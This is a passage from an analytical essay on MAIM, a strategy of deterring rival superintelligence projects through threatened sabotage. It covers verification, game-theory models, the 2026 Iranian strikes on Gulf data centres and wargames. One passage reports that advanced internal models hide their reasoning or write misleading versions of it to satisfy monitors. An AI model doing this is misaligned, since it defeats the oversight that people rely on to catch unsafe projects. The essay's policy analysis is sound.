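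Recruiting an employee as a spy might not give a clearer answer, because people inside a lab may not know how much AI is speeding them up. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In earlier research, METR had also found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys.

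The models are also an unreliable source of evidence. Researchers have long monitored AI systems by reading the reasoning the systems write out before acting. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version to satisfy the people monitoring them. An inspector who relied on these records could pass a project that its own developers had misunderstood.

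The dispute over Anthropic's thresholds is a bigger problem for MAIM than anything in the 2025 exchange. It arose even though the company had written the thresholds itself, for its own use, and had invited the inspectors in. A hostile government would be applying its own threshold to a project that was trying to keep it out. If a recursion took six months, an 11-week inspection would use up nearly half of it before anyone had decided what to do about the result. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed outside evaluators from several organizations at the company, with access similar to that of its own risk staff. That would save time if the evaluators were already in place when a recursion began. If Chinese labs did the same, each government might at least have a steady series of figures to compare.

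Technical methods are more likely to help monitor chips than to help monitor research. Hendrycks and Khoja mention location verification and AI-assisted inspections of data centres, and describe the work on them since March 2025 as early but promising. One way to verify a chip's location is to time its reply to a signal from a trusted computer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. If the chip has a secret key that nobody can copy, another chip cannot answer in its place. The test can help catch smugglers who move registered chips abroad, but it cannot find unregistered chips or show what a chip is computing or whether a person is directing the work.

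Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, give a more general reason for these limits. Nuclear programmes need distinctive facilities that do little else, whereas civilian and military AI often run on the same equipment and do the same things. Checking an agreement would therefore mean looking deep into a country's military and economic secrets, a situation they call a "dead zone" for arms control. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognizable, for example by giving it distinct hardware or watermarks. This might help inspectors identify a weapon, but it would help them much less with a recursion, which could take place entirely inside a civilian company.

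Abecassis proposes moving the red line to activities that outsiders can see. States would threaten to respond if a rival built advanced chip factories or concentrated enough computing power in data centres to train leading models. These large physical projects take years, so rivals would have time to notice and object. Because the line would come long before a recursion, it would also address salami slicing and the short distance from permitted to forbidden use. He accepts that it would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI, since its purpose is to prevent advanced AI development altogether.

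DeepSeek's success is a problem for this remedy too, because better algorithms let a smaller cluster do the work of a larger one. States would have to keep lowering the limit, as Yudkowsky proposed for his moratorium, without knowing exactly what their rivals' algorithms could do. Still, a limit that is somewhat too high is easier to enforce than one that nobody can measure.

Hendrycks and Khoja allow for earlier lines, but expect a looser standoff to come first. That order has become harder to follow because the leading companies had already built the large data centres by 2026. Limiting concentrated computing power would now require governments to shut existing sites or open them to inspection, and the American sites belong to some of the most valuable companies in the world.

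## 2025: would the threat stop a rival or start a war?

Rivals might agree on what counts as a forbidden project, spot one in time, and still fail to stop it. Three of the seven conditions in MIRI's analysis concern this problem. The builder must believe that its rival is able and willing to carry out the threat, and the threatened loss must outweigh what the builder hopes to gain. Critics questioned all three conditions in 2025, and several thought the threat could cause the war it was meant to prevent.

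### Hundreds of targets

RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) were among the first to object to *Superintelligence Strategy*. Their response, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, came out the same month. According to Mazarr's later summary, they argued that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

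A state that only wanted to interrupt one recursion might need to hit far fewer. But it would also have to keep the project from recovering, and Wildeford and Delaney point out that the owner can rebuild data centres or move the training elsewhere. The speed of recovery depends largely on the supply of new chips. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year, and an attack destroys 90% of the stock but doesn't affect the supply of new chips. The next year's deliveries equal the whole stock before the attack, so the country regains its original stock in about 11 months. It reaches twice that stock a little over six months later than it would have without the attack, and four times that stock only about three and a half months later. The delay shrinks because the lost chips would have been a shrinking share of the total.

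These invented figures leave out the time it takes to build new data halls and power connections, and frightened investors might refuse to pay for them. But a government could shorten the delay by taking chips from other companies and giving them to the damaged project. An attacker could do more lasting harm by hitting the factories that make the best chips. Most of those are in Taiwan, though, so the attack would draw in other countries and might cut off the attacker's own supply.

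Delaney describes an easier method, in which China inserts malicious code into an American training run, or just says it has. Washington might then not trust the finished model with military work, which is the work most likely to give the United States dominance. This would not reduce the danger of losing control of AI, and a developer that went ahead with a model it suspected of containing hostile code would, if anything, have less control over it.

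The RAND researchers' point about timing seems stronger than their point about numbers. An early attack has little evidence to justify it, because there is no obvious threshold for launching one. A late attack may fail, because a rival that has already reached superintelligence could use it to block the attack. Mazarr calls this ability a veto over the other side's strategy. If a recursion takes months or years, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, there should be some time between too early and too late to attack, but neither side would know when that period began or ended. Rehman and colleagues feared that governments would watch each other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and that this could lead to "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

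### Is racing still worth it?

Rehman and colleagues also argued that a state loses its AI programme whether it halts the programme itself or has it sabotaged. If the two losses are about equal, the state may as well carry on and hope that nobody stops it.

Some invented numbers help to show when this is right. Say that winning the race is worth 100 to a state and holding back is worth 20. If the state races, a rival sabotages the project successfully with probability *q*. In that case the state gets nothing and also suffers an added cost *C*, which covers any harm beyond the loss of the project. Racing pays if

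(1 − *q*) × 100 − *q* × *C* > 20

or, rearranged, if *q* is less than 80 / (100 + *C*). When the added cost is only 10, sabotage has to succeed about 73% of the time to deter the builder. When it is 100, a success rate of 40% is enough.

The RAND objection assumes that a state gains nothing by holding back and loses only the project if it is sabotaged. In that case, the state does better by racing unless sabotage is certain to work. But holding back usually has some value, because the state keeps its chips and researchers, can go on building and selling the kinds of AI that its rivals tolerate, and may get those rivals to hold back too. The objection is therefore too strong as stated, though a threat only to break the project still has to be very reliable.

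The threat probably would not be that reliable, because the rival has to notice the project, decide to attack, and succeed. If each step has an 80% chance, the overall chance is about 51%, well short of 73%. To deter the builder at 51%, the added cost would have to rise to about 56. A rival that doubts it can stop the project therefore has a reason to threaten other things, such as the power grid or the wider economy. Such threats would shift its strategy from denial to punishment, at the top of the escalation ladder.

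The builder may not believe a threat of punishment, a weakness Freedman described in NATO's nuclear threats. Suppose the rival raises the added penalty from 10 to 100, and the builder lowers its estimate of the chance that the rival would dare to attack from 80% to 40%. The overall chance of successful sabotage falls to about 26%. Racing is then worth about 49 to the builder, up from about 44 under the milder threat, so the harsher threat deters slightly less.

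Offering more to the state that holds back may work where neither threat does. If that state can count on a share of the benefits, making restraint worth 50 instead of 20, the milder threat needs to succeed only about 45% of the time, so 51% is enough. This supports the cooperative side of MAIM, since Hendrycks and Khoja present deterrence as a route to agreements. A government that took the risk of losing control seriously would also value winning at less than 100 and would be easier to deter. But the builder has to believe the offer too, and it has reason to doubt assurances from a rival that has been preparing to sabotage it.

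In reply to RAND, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival, because it would still raise the rival's costs and push it towards safer methods. These are real benefits, but a state that races on through repeated sabotage has not been deterred, and every act of sabotage gives it a reason to hit back. Their reply shows that sabotage could help slow a rival, but not that a standoff would keep the peace.

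### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that they think make mutual assured destruction work, and ask whether MAIM has them.

| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney on MAIM |
|---|---|
| A clear red line | Missing |
| An attack is visible in time to react | Missing, because AI work can be hidden or hard to assess |
| The victim knows who attacked | Missing |
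| The ability to retaliate survives a first strike | Unclear |
| Retaliation is very likely to succeed | Unclear |
| The weapons are hard to lose control of | Unclear, because an AI system might escape control |
| Both sides understand all this | Missing so far |

Hendrycks and Khoja object that MAIM should not be judged by the standards of retaliation, because it relies on acting first. They argue that it works even if nobody can identify the saboteur.

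They are right that a state making the threat doesn't need forces that can survive a first strike, because sabotaging one country's AI project would not normally stop that country from sabotaging someone else's. A commenter defending MAIM on Wildeford and Delaney's article made the related point that parts of the comparison seem to be about two AIs attacking each other, while MAIM concerns attacks on the projects that build them.

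The answer on attribution is only half right. A builder may well hold back out of fear of an unknown saboteur, but if it goes ahead and somebody ruins its training run, identifying the saboteur matters a great deal. Hendrycks and Khoja name Russia as a country with a weak AI programme that might be especially tempted to act. If Russia covertly sabotaged an American project, Washington could easily blame China, its main competitor, and retaliate against the wrong nuclear power.

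Losing control of the weapons is a separate issue, because that risk is one of the reasons for having MAIM. A nuclear missile is inert, so a country can keep it for decades without using it. Nobody has shown that a superintelligence could be stored as safely, so the threat has to stop the project before it is finished.

That leaves the chance of success, which mattered so much in the 73% example, and mutual understanding. Hendrycks and Khoja expect security officials in Washington and Beijing to grasp the stakes. They note that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. They also think attitudes can change, since MAD would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. But in 2026 Mazarr saw little sign of such a change. American officials assumed that they were ahead and could stay ahead, and most reports on Chinese official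 thinking described a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. Agencies can routinely prepare attacks on data centres, but deterrence also requires political leaders to expect such attacks, and that expectation takes longer to form.

### Deterring the saboteur

Wildeford and Delaney's biggest objection is that a state can also deter sabotage. The first Trump administration said in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese cyberattack on an American AI project could therefore risk nuclear war, and a missile strike on a data centre would risk it more. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might prefer the chance of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

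The saboteur also has to weigh retaliation. Suppose an American victory would do China 100 units of harm, and an attack has a 40% chance of preventing it. The attack is then worth 40 to China on average, so it makes sense only if the expected harm from American retaliation is below 40. But in the earlier example, a 40% success rate deterred the builder only when the attack also did 100 units of added damage. China would have to expect the United States to suffer that damage, lose its project, and respond with less than half as much harm. Deterrence is most plausible when sabotage is both mild and reliable, but the evidence for reliability is the weakest part of the case.

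The commenter defending MAIM accepted that a state could protect its project by threatening all-out retaliation, and considered this "effective hardening" plausible, though destabilizing. A government could make such a threat quickly and without building anything. A promise not to build underground bunkers would be of little use if governments could get much the same protection this way.

Fear of war would restrain the United States as well as China. Delaney argues that American voters care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and that China would probably accept limits on its own AI if it was frightened enough to attack. On the other side, he notes that China has issued many "final warnings" in the past that came to little, so Washington might think it was bluffing. Leaders might also see negotiation under threat as weakness. Delaney breaks the question into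 steps and gives his own probability for each:

- a 70% chance that China will expect the United States to leave it almost powerless if the Americans alone develop superintelligence;
- a 60% chance that, if so, China will attack and delay American AI by at least six months;
- a 60% chance that, if so, the United States will back down.

These multiply to about 25%, which Delaney gives as the chance that this dynamic will slow AI substantially. The same figures imply a chance of about 17% that China attacks and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). The estimates are rough personal judgements, and he acknowledges that the last two steps affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects a strong response. Because his second step requires China to carry out attacks that work, the 25% is mostly the chance that coercion succeeds after the threat alone has failed,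 which is what supporters would be relying on.

Rehman and colleagues called MAIM's threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the description fits a bid for total dominance much better, and that sabotaging such a bid is self-defence. That may be fair ethically, but it does little to reduce the danger of war. As Wildeford and Delaney observe, the world currently treats training an AI system as normal business and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable. An American government that thought its companies were building a commercial product would regard a Chinese attack on the data centres as aggression, even if China called it self-defence.

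The second reply is that racing towards superintelligence creates the danger, with or without MAIM. Russia might resort to preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models, so agreed and limited forms of sabotage would be an improvement. This is probably the best argument for MAIM, but it depends on how likely a frightened state is to start a war. Steering that state towards cyberattacks makes sense if the risk is high, but preparing and announcing attacks could add more danger than it removes if the risk is low.

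### When states attack preventively

Two RAND researchers, Burdette and Demelash (2025), tried to estimate that risk in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They applied research on preventive war to AGI, using three scenarios for how such a war might start, and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

RAND also published the analysis as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, and Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes its four main variables: the kind of power shift a state expects, how well preventive measures would work, what they would cost, and whether the state thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable. The risk of preventive attack is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be fast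 and the first country's lead to last.

*Superintelligence Strategy* encourages these beliefs. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a dilemma this creates for people who advise governments. Telling leaders how powerful AI could become seems obviously right, but leaders who are convinced of it are more likely to consider an attack. MAIM cannot avoid this dilemma, because governments won't threaten rivals over superintelligence unless they are worried about it.

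The second and third variables are an even bigger problem for MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to be unfortified and remote, which would make the threat more believable and so should make states less willing to start a dangerous project. But by Burdette and Demelash's reasoning, it should also make states more willing to attack a rival's project, because a preventive attack would be more effective and have fewer downsides for the attacker. Which effect is larger depends on how often governments misjudge what their rivals are doing, and the false alarms in the earlier example suggest they could do so often.

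Burdette and Demelash instead recommend spreading out, hardening and duplicating data centres so that an attack achieves little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) later built a strategy on this kind of resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Resilience would make war over AI less attractive, but it would also remove the means of stopping a reckless project.

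Burdette and Demelash also think a preventive attack is relatively more likely when a state is trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it is trying to prevent one. Discussions of MAIM usually focus on the second case, in which a country that is behind, such as China, threatens the leader. A plausible reason for the difference is that a state with a monopoly would have AGI to help it attack and would face a weaker opponent. A country that is behind would have to attack a rival at least as strong as itself, without yet knowing how much the rival's lead will matter.

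If they are right, the most dangerous moment may come after one country has crossed the line. That country could then sabotage everyone else's projects and say it was enforcing MAIM. The others could threaten little except punishment. Hendrycks and colleagues would presumably regard such an attack as part of a bid for dominance, which their regime is meant to prevent earlier. But if states generally accepted that they may sabotage dangerous AI projects, the leader would have a convenient excuse.

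### The strikes in the Gulf

People arguing about sabotage had few real cases to draw on until Iran attacked data centres in the Gulf in 2026. The attacks began before dawn on 1 March, when Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates. The attacks that morning also damaged a third site, in Bahrain. Murphy, in *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers*, says this was the first time a country deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime, though spies and hackers had long targeted them. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

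Iran does not appear to have been trying to stop an AI project. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence research institute RUSI, suggests that Iran may have wanted to harm the Gulf states and American technology companies, to disrupt or learn about military computing, or to make ordinary people feel the war by interrupting banking and payments. The Revolutionary Guards told state media that they wanted to find out what part the sites played in supporting enemy forces. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli armed forces were using them.

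A state trying to sabotage a recursion would lack the same information. Cloud companies don't publish lists of their customers or say where each customer's work runs, and they can move it between regions. RUSI explains that this uncertainty also makes such attacks hard to justify legally. International law protects civilian sites, and even if a data centre does some military work, the expected military benefit has to outweigh the harm to civilians. A government could better justify hitting a site that did only AI research, but it would first have to know that such a site existed. The owner could also weaken that justification by running civilian software, such as banking systems, in the same building.

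The damage was lasting. In September, about six months after the first strikes, Amazon said it could not restore the data held only in one of its three UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). This counts against the view that an attack on a data centre would disrupt it for only days or weeks. It also shows that a state far weaker than the United States can do such damage with drones that cost very little compared with their targets.

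But Amazon still planned to expand, and Haranas put its 2026 infrastructure commitment at $220 billion. Amazon could also send its cloud customers to other regions. A large training run is harder to move, so the strikes don't show how long one would take to recover.

The attacks may have discouraged new construction. Before the war, the Emirates had planned a five-gigawatt data centre complex, and officials said OpenAI would eventually take a fifth of it. By September OpenAI had still not signed a lease and the deal had apparently stalled, according to *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report republished by MSN. OpenAI did not comment, so the cause may have been something else. If the war was the cause, the risk of attack affected where a company wanted to build, but did not persuade it to stop building altogether. A company that avoids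 Abu Dhabi can build in Texas, where an attacker would have to strike the United States itself.

The strikes are also weak evidence about escalation. Iran launched them the day after the United States and Israel began bombing it, so they could not have started that war. Iran has no nuclear weapons, and the buildings were in third countries. The strikes therefore don't show what would happen if China or the United States attacked the other's data centres in peacetime, which is the attack MAIM requires each to threaten.

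## 2025 and 2026: what game theory and simulation exercises show

No great power is known to have sabotaged another's bid for superintelligence, so researchers have turned to game theory and role-playing exercises. A game-theory model specifies the players, their choices and what each outcome is worth to them. Researchers then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices where no player would gain by changing only its own choice. Of four recent models of the AI race, three leave out sabotage, so they cannot test MAIM directly. They do help to show how strong the temptation to race is, which any threat would have to overcome.

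### Why a worse disaster might not slow a race

The most pessimistic model comes from David Tan, a finance researcher, who first posted it in December 2025. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, imagines two states racing to AGI. Each can deploy it now and become the leader, or wait and become the follower. The AGI is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is safe, the leader gains its value *V* and the follower gets almost nothing. If it is unsafe, both lose *D*. Only the leader pays the investment cost *I*. If the follower gets nothing at all, the expected payoffs are:

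Leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: −(1 − π)*D*

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. The state deploys once *V* exceeds *I* / π, however large *D* is.

Tan compares this with a nuclear standoff. There π is the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, and *V* is what that would be worth. Waiting preserves the peace, which counts as zero. The attacker now needs *V* to exceed (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π, which rises with *D*. With an investment cost of 10 and a 50% chance of success, the thresholds are:

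| Cost of disaster | Value needed for a nuclear first strike | Value needed to deploy AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1,020 | 20 |

The more destructive a nuclear war would be, the more reason a state has not to strike first, because holding back avoids the war it would have risked. But Tan assumes that if a state decides against deploying AGI, its rival will deploy it instead, with the same chance of disaster, so holding back does not reduce the risk.

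Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the values of AGI at which a state deploys even though it expects to lose by deploying. In this example, the region runs from 20 to 120 when the loss from the disaster is 100, and from 20 to 1,020 when the loss is 1,000. A worse disaster therefore widens the region but doesn't make states more cautious, because they still deploy once the value of AGI exceeds 20.

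The contrast between the two cases comes from what Tan assumes about waiting. In the nuclear case the rival does nothing, and in the AGI case it is certain to deploy. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability *r* if the first state waits, and that otherwise nothing happens. The threshold becomes

(*I* + (1 − *r*)(1 − π)*D*) / π

Tan's AGI result follows when *r* is 1, and the nuclear result when it is 0. When *r* is 0.8, deployment must be worth 40 to a state before it deploys if the disaster would cause a loss of 100, and 220 if the loss would be 1,000. The size of the disaster therefore affects the decision whenever waiting has some chance of preventing it.

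In Tan's model, states cannot sabotage each other. If they could, a state that waited could try to stop its rival, which would lower *r* and give it less reason to deploy first. Sabotage would also hurt a racing state more than one that holds back, and unequal harms do not cancel out. Tan's own proposal also relies on an unequal penalty. A regulator would make the leader deposit money before deployment and would keep it if the leader deployed an AGI without an independent safety certificate. The penalty would have to be 2*D* to make the leader as cautious as the two states' joint interest requires, because each would lose *D* in the disaster. Tan accepts that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe. MAIM would need no deposit, but its penalty would depend on a rival's willingness to attack.

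The other remedy is to share the gains. If the follower is sure of half, leading has no advantage and the race stops. With the figures above, the follower's share must be about 45% for the states' choices to match their joint interest when the loss from a disaster is 100, and 49.5% when it is 1,000. This agrees with the earlier example of a sabotage threat, in which a better offer to the state that held back had more effect than a harsher punishment. But the follower would have to trust the winner to share the gains once it no longer needed the follower's cooperation.

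A state that believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's has an extra reason to hurry. If it puts its own chance of safety at 50% and the rival's at 45%, the value at which it would deploy an AGI falls from 20 to 10 when the harm from a disaster is set at 100. When the harm is set at 1,000, the state would deploy even a worthless AGI to keep its rival from going first. Warnings about the danger could therefore lead governments that take them seriously to move faster, if each thinks its own AGI would be safer.

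Tan also expects monitoring to make a race safer early on but more dangerous near the end. A leader that can see its rival is years behind can take time to work on safety. But a laggard that sees the leader about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own. If the laggard could sabotage the leader, it might do that instead. Supporters of MAIM would prefer sabotage to an unsafe deployment, though they would want the threat of sabotage to have deterred the leader much sooner.

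### When holding back pays

The size of the disaster matters more in an earlier RAND model. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which covers losing control of the AGI, misuse of it, and conflict between great powers. If only one country accelerates, the other reaches AGI first with probability *x*, which is below one half.

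Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 30%. If the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%. Coming first is worth 80 more than coming second, so accelerating gains 16 on average and costs *c*. Restraint by both is therefore stable if *c* is more than 16, or in general if

*c* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

Below that level, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither accelerated. Above it, they are in a coordination game, where mutual restraint and a race are both stable. The race is stable because a country whose rival is accelerating incurs *c* anyway, and slowing down alone would only make it more likely to come second.

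This is the same cancellation that Tan found. Tan points out that Abraham and colleagues model the choice before a race begins, while the newer model starts with the race already under way, so the two results are compatible. A large enough shared danger can keep a race from starting, but it does not give one side a reason to stop alone in either model. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) had described the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint if it can trust the other to show restraint too. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) likewise argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country.

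Abraham and colleagues also model the game over many rounds, with some chance of AGI arriving in each. Until it does, the countries earn interim returns from ordinary AI. If *c* is 10 in the example above, accelerating still yields a net gain of 6 when AGI arrives. Countries can still prefer restraint if it earns them more than accelerating does in the meantime. Cooperation gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, because the extra return needed rises from about 0.7 per round when AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round to 6 when the chance is 50%.

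One version of the repeated game comes close to deterrence. Both countries promise to hold back, and if either breaks the promise, both accelerate from then on. The resulting race hurts the country that imposes it as a punishment, and it comes too late if the cheating country reaches AGI in the round when it cheats. Sabotage, by contrast, could stop the cheater's project. Either punishment requires the countries to detect cheating, and Abraham and colleagues conclude that aligned incentives will not produce cooperation without robust verification.

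*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) extends this work by examining when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. In its model, a frontrunner and a laggard can each race or pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. A catastrophe does harm *C* to each state, and *C* can be greater than 1. The winner has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it raced and no chance if it paused.

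In Roussel and colleagues' model, the danger depends only on what the winner did. A state that pauses while its rival races still reduces the risk, because it might win anyway, so they find conditions in which a state should pause even if its rival doesn't. In the RAND model, by contrast, one accelerating country is enough to bring the full harm on both.

If the rival pauses, a state should pause too when

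*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e^−*B*) × *L* − 1

Here *L* is the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice, and *B* measures how much speed a state gains by neglecting safety. A similar formula covers a rival that races. For two evenly matched states, the formulas give these thresholds for *C*, measured against the value of a safe win:

| Conditions | A pause by both is stable from | Pausing pays even against a racing rival from |
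|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times the value of a safe win, and both pause if it is more than 8.9 times that value. Between those thresholds, a pause and a race are both stable, and which one results depends on trust. A smaller prize or a less predictable race makes a pause easier to reach.

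When one state is well ahead, the model can produce a mixed result that Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Suppose the frontrunner would win nine times out of ten if both states made the same choice, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty. If *C* is between about 1 and 3.7, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, because racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10% to 33%. The model doesn't include sabotage, but sabotage would be most useful in this case. The careful frontrunner, not the laggard, needs the threat of sabotage so that it can pause without being overtaken.

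The pause in this model is safer than a real one would be, because it removes all risk of catastrophe. One of the two states still wins after it, so the pause addresses the danger of losing control of AI but leaves the loser exposed to domination. Roussel and colleagues describe their uncertainty variable as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but one side always wins in their equations, so the variable is better read as the amount of luck in the race.

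*C* has to be the cost that governments perceive, so the threshold of 1.6 may be harder to reach than it looks, even though most people would consider extinction far more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost has been rising, and cite opinion polls, the new AI safety institutes, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) offer contrary evidence in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, noting that the Trump administration has announced its pursuit of "global AI dominance" but shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the goals its makers intended. Polls and summit declarations commit the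 American government to little, so its actions are probably the better guide to what it believes.

### A model that includes sabotage

Philip Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, 2026) models the race as a series of interactions between the United States and China, and it allows sabotage. In the first version, a prisoner's dilemma played once, both countries' economies grow fastest if they cooperate, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other.

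This supports one part of MAIM and undermines another. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to interfere with each other's projects by default, and in Root's first version they do. But a deterrent threat has to be conditional. A builder holds back because it expects that its rival will then leave it alone. If sabotage is the better choice whatever the other side does, a state that holds back gets sabotaged too and gains nothing by holding back. Both sides would steadily damage each other. That might delay superintelligence, but through actual attacks, which Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to avoid.

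The conclusion depends on sabotage being worthwhile even against a country that poses no immediate threat. That is plausible for cheap, deniable hacking between economic rivals, but much less so for missile strikes. A model that treated each level of escalation separately might show constant interference at the lowest levels and deterrence at higher ones.

Root then adds AGI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the competition less stable. The finding on repeated play conflicts with Abraham and colleagues, who find that patient countries can sustain cooperation over many rounds. Repetition lets players reward restraint, but if they can damage each other, it also gives them more chances to do it.

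In the last version, risks from misuse, misaligned AI and proliferation build up over time and could create conditions for the two countries to cooperate on nonproliferation. This fits Hendrycks's view that great powers share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from everyone else. The result also suggests that cooperation might begin with proliferation, the danger that threats of sabotage do least to reduce.

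### What players did in exercises

Simulation exercises replace the equations with people who play governments or companies and respond to one another. Abecassis's essay setting out the seven conditions for deterrence also drew on two such exercises, Superintelligence Rising and one based on *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario about rapid AI progress. Players in these games sabotaged one another's projects, which slowed AI development but never halted it.

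This finding counts against the idea that a threat of sabotage makes racing pointless. In the earlier worked example, a mild threat deterred the builder only if sabotage had about a 73% chance of success. But the designers or referees of such a game decide how much damage an attack does, so the finding partly reflects their judgement about how quickly a project recovers. Because the players did attack, these games show more about sabotage after deterrence has failed than about whether a threat can stop a project from starting.

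Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game about the AI race that usually has four teams, some playing governments such as China and the United States. The game's developers reported that governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military action to keep the leader from deploying its most powerful AI. They said this concern had grown over time. Companies tended to stress safety to governments but gave it low priority internally. The developers also found that governments were constantly catching up with the effects of the previous generation of AI unless they regulated the pace of progress or invested in anticipating what came next.

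The companies behaved like the players in the models, who neglect safety because of competition. In three of the four models, players cannot use military force, which is an important omission given that people playing governments resorted to it. The governments' slowness is a particular problem for MAIM, which depends on acting in time.

Players may also be more willing to attack than real leaders would be, because nobody dies in a game and the players know from the start that AI will transform the world. Rendall and colleagues think real policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless activity. But they think a state that feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might risk nuclear war, as the United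 States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the rival's AI was plainly improving itself rapidly. The games usually put players in something like that exceptional situation, so they provide little evidence of how often it would arise.

RAND has run a series of exercises about the arrival of AGI. In one, *Infinite Potential*, participants acted as a committee of senior American national security officials and recommended a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who was responsible before they could shape an international response. The exercise does not test MAIM, because the attackers were not a rival state, but it supports the objection that attribution matters once an attack has happened.

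All such exercises have a statistical problem. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, an article about wargames that claim to offer systematic experiments, criticizes most of the games it reviewed for having too few runs, too few controls and no adequate measure of statistical significance. If sabotage would really halt a project in one game out of five, there would still be about an 11% chance of seeing no halts in ten games. Sabotage could therefore succeed fairly often even if it never did so in a handful of games. The players' backgrounds and the referees' decisions add further uncertainty.

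A two-player game such as RAND's Breakwater (2026) needs fewer people, so it should be easier to repeat. But it cannot include the companies that build the AI, or a third country such as Russia, as separate players. The four models have the same limitation because they also have only two players.

One small exercise in which a losing government attacks is enough to show that designers should plan for it, but even a dozen cannot establish how likely it is. The game-theory models show exactly which assumption produces a result, such as Tan's assumption that the rival will certainly deploy, but they cannot show whether the assumption is true. To test deterrence, researchers would have to run the same scenario many times, allowing sabotage in half the runs and ruling it out in the rest, and compare how often players started a forbidden project in each half.

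## February to April 2026: deterring attacks on AI projects instead

Supporters of MAIM see a rival's AI project as the danger and the threat of attack as the remedy. In 2026 RAND published two proposals motivated by the opposite worry, that a government frightened by a rival's progress will attack the rival's AI industry and start a war. Mazarr's came out in February, and Frelinger and Mueller's in April. Mazarr and Mueller had also worked on RAND's 2025 critique, which warned that MAIM could lead to a hair-trigger standoff.

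If states mainly need to prevent attacks on AI projects, they should make data centres hard to damage, which is the opposite of MAIM's advice to leave them exposed.

### Resilient Equilibrium

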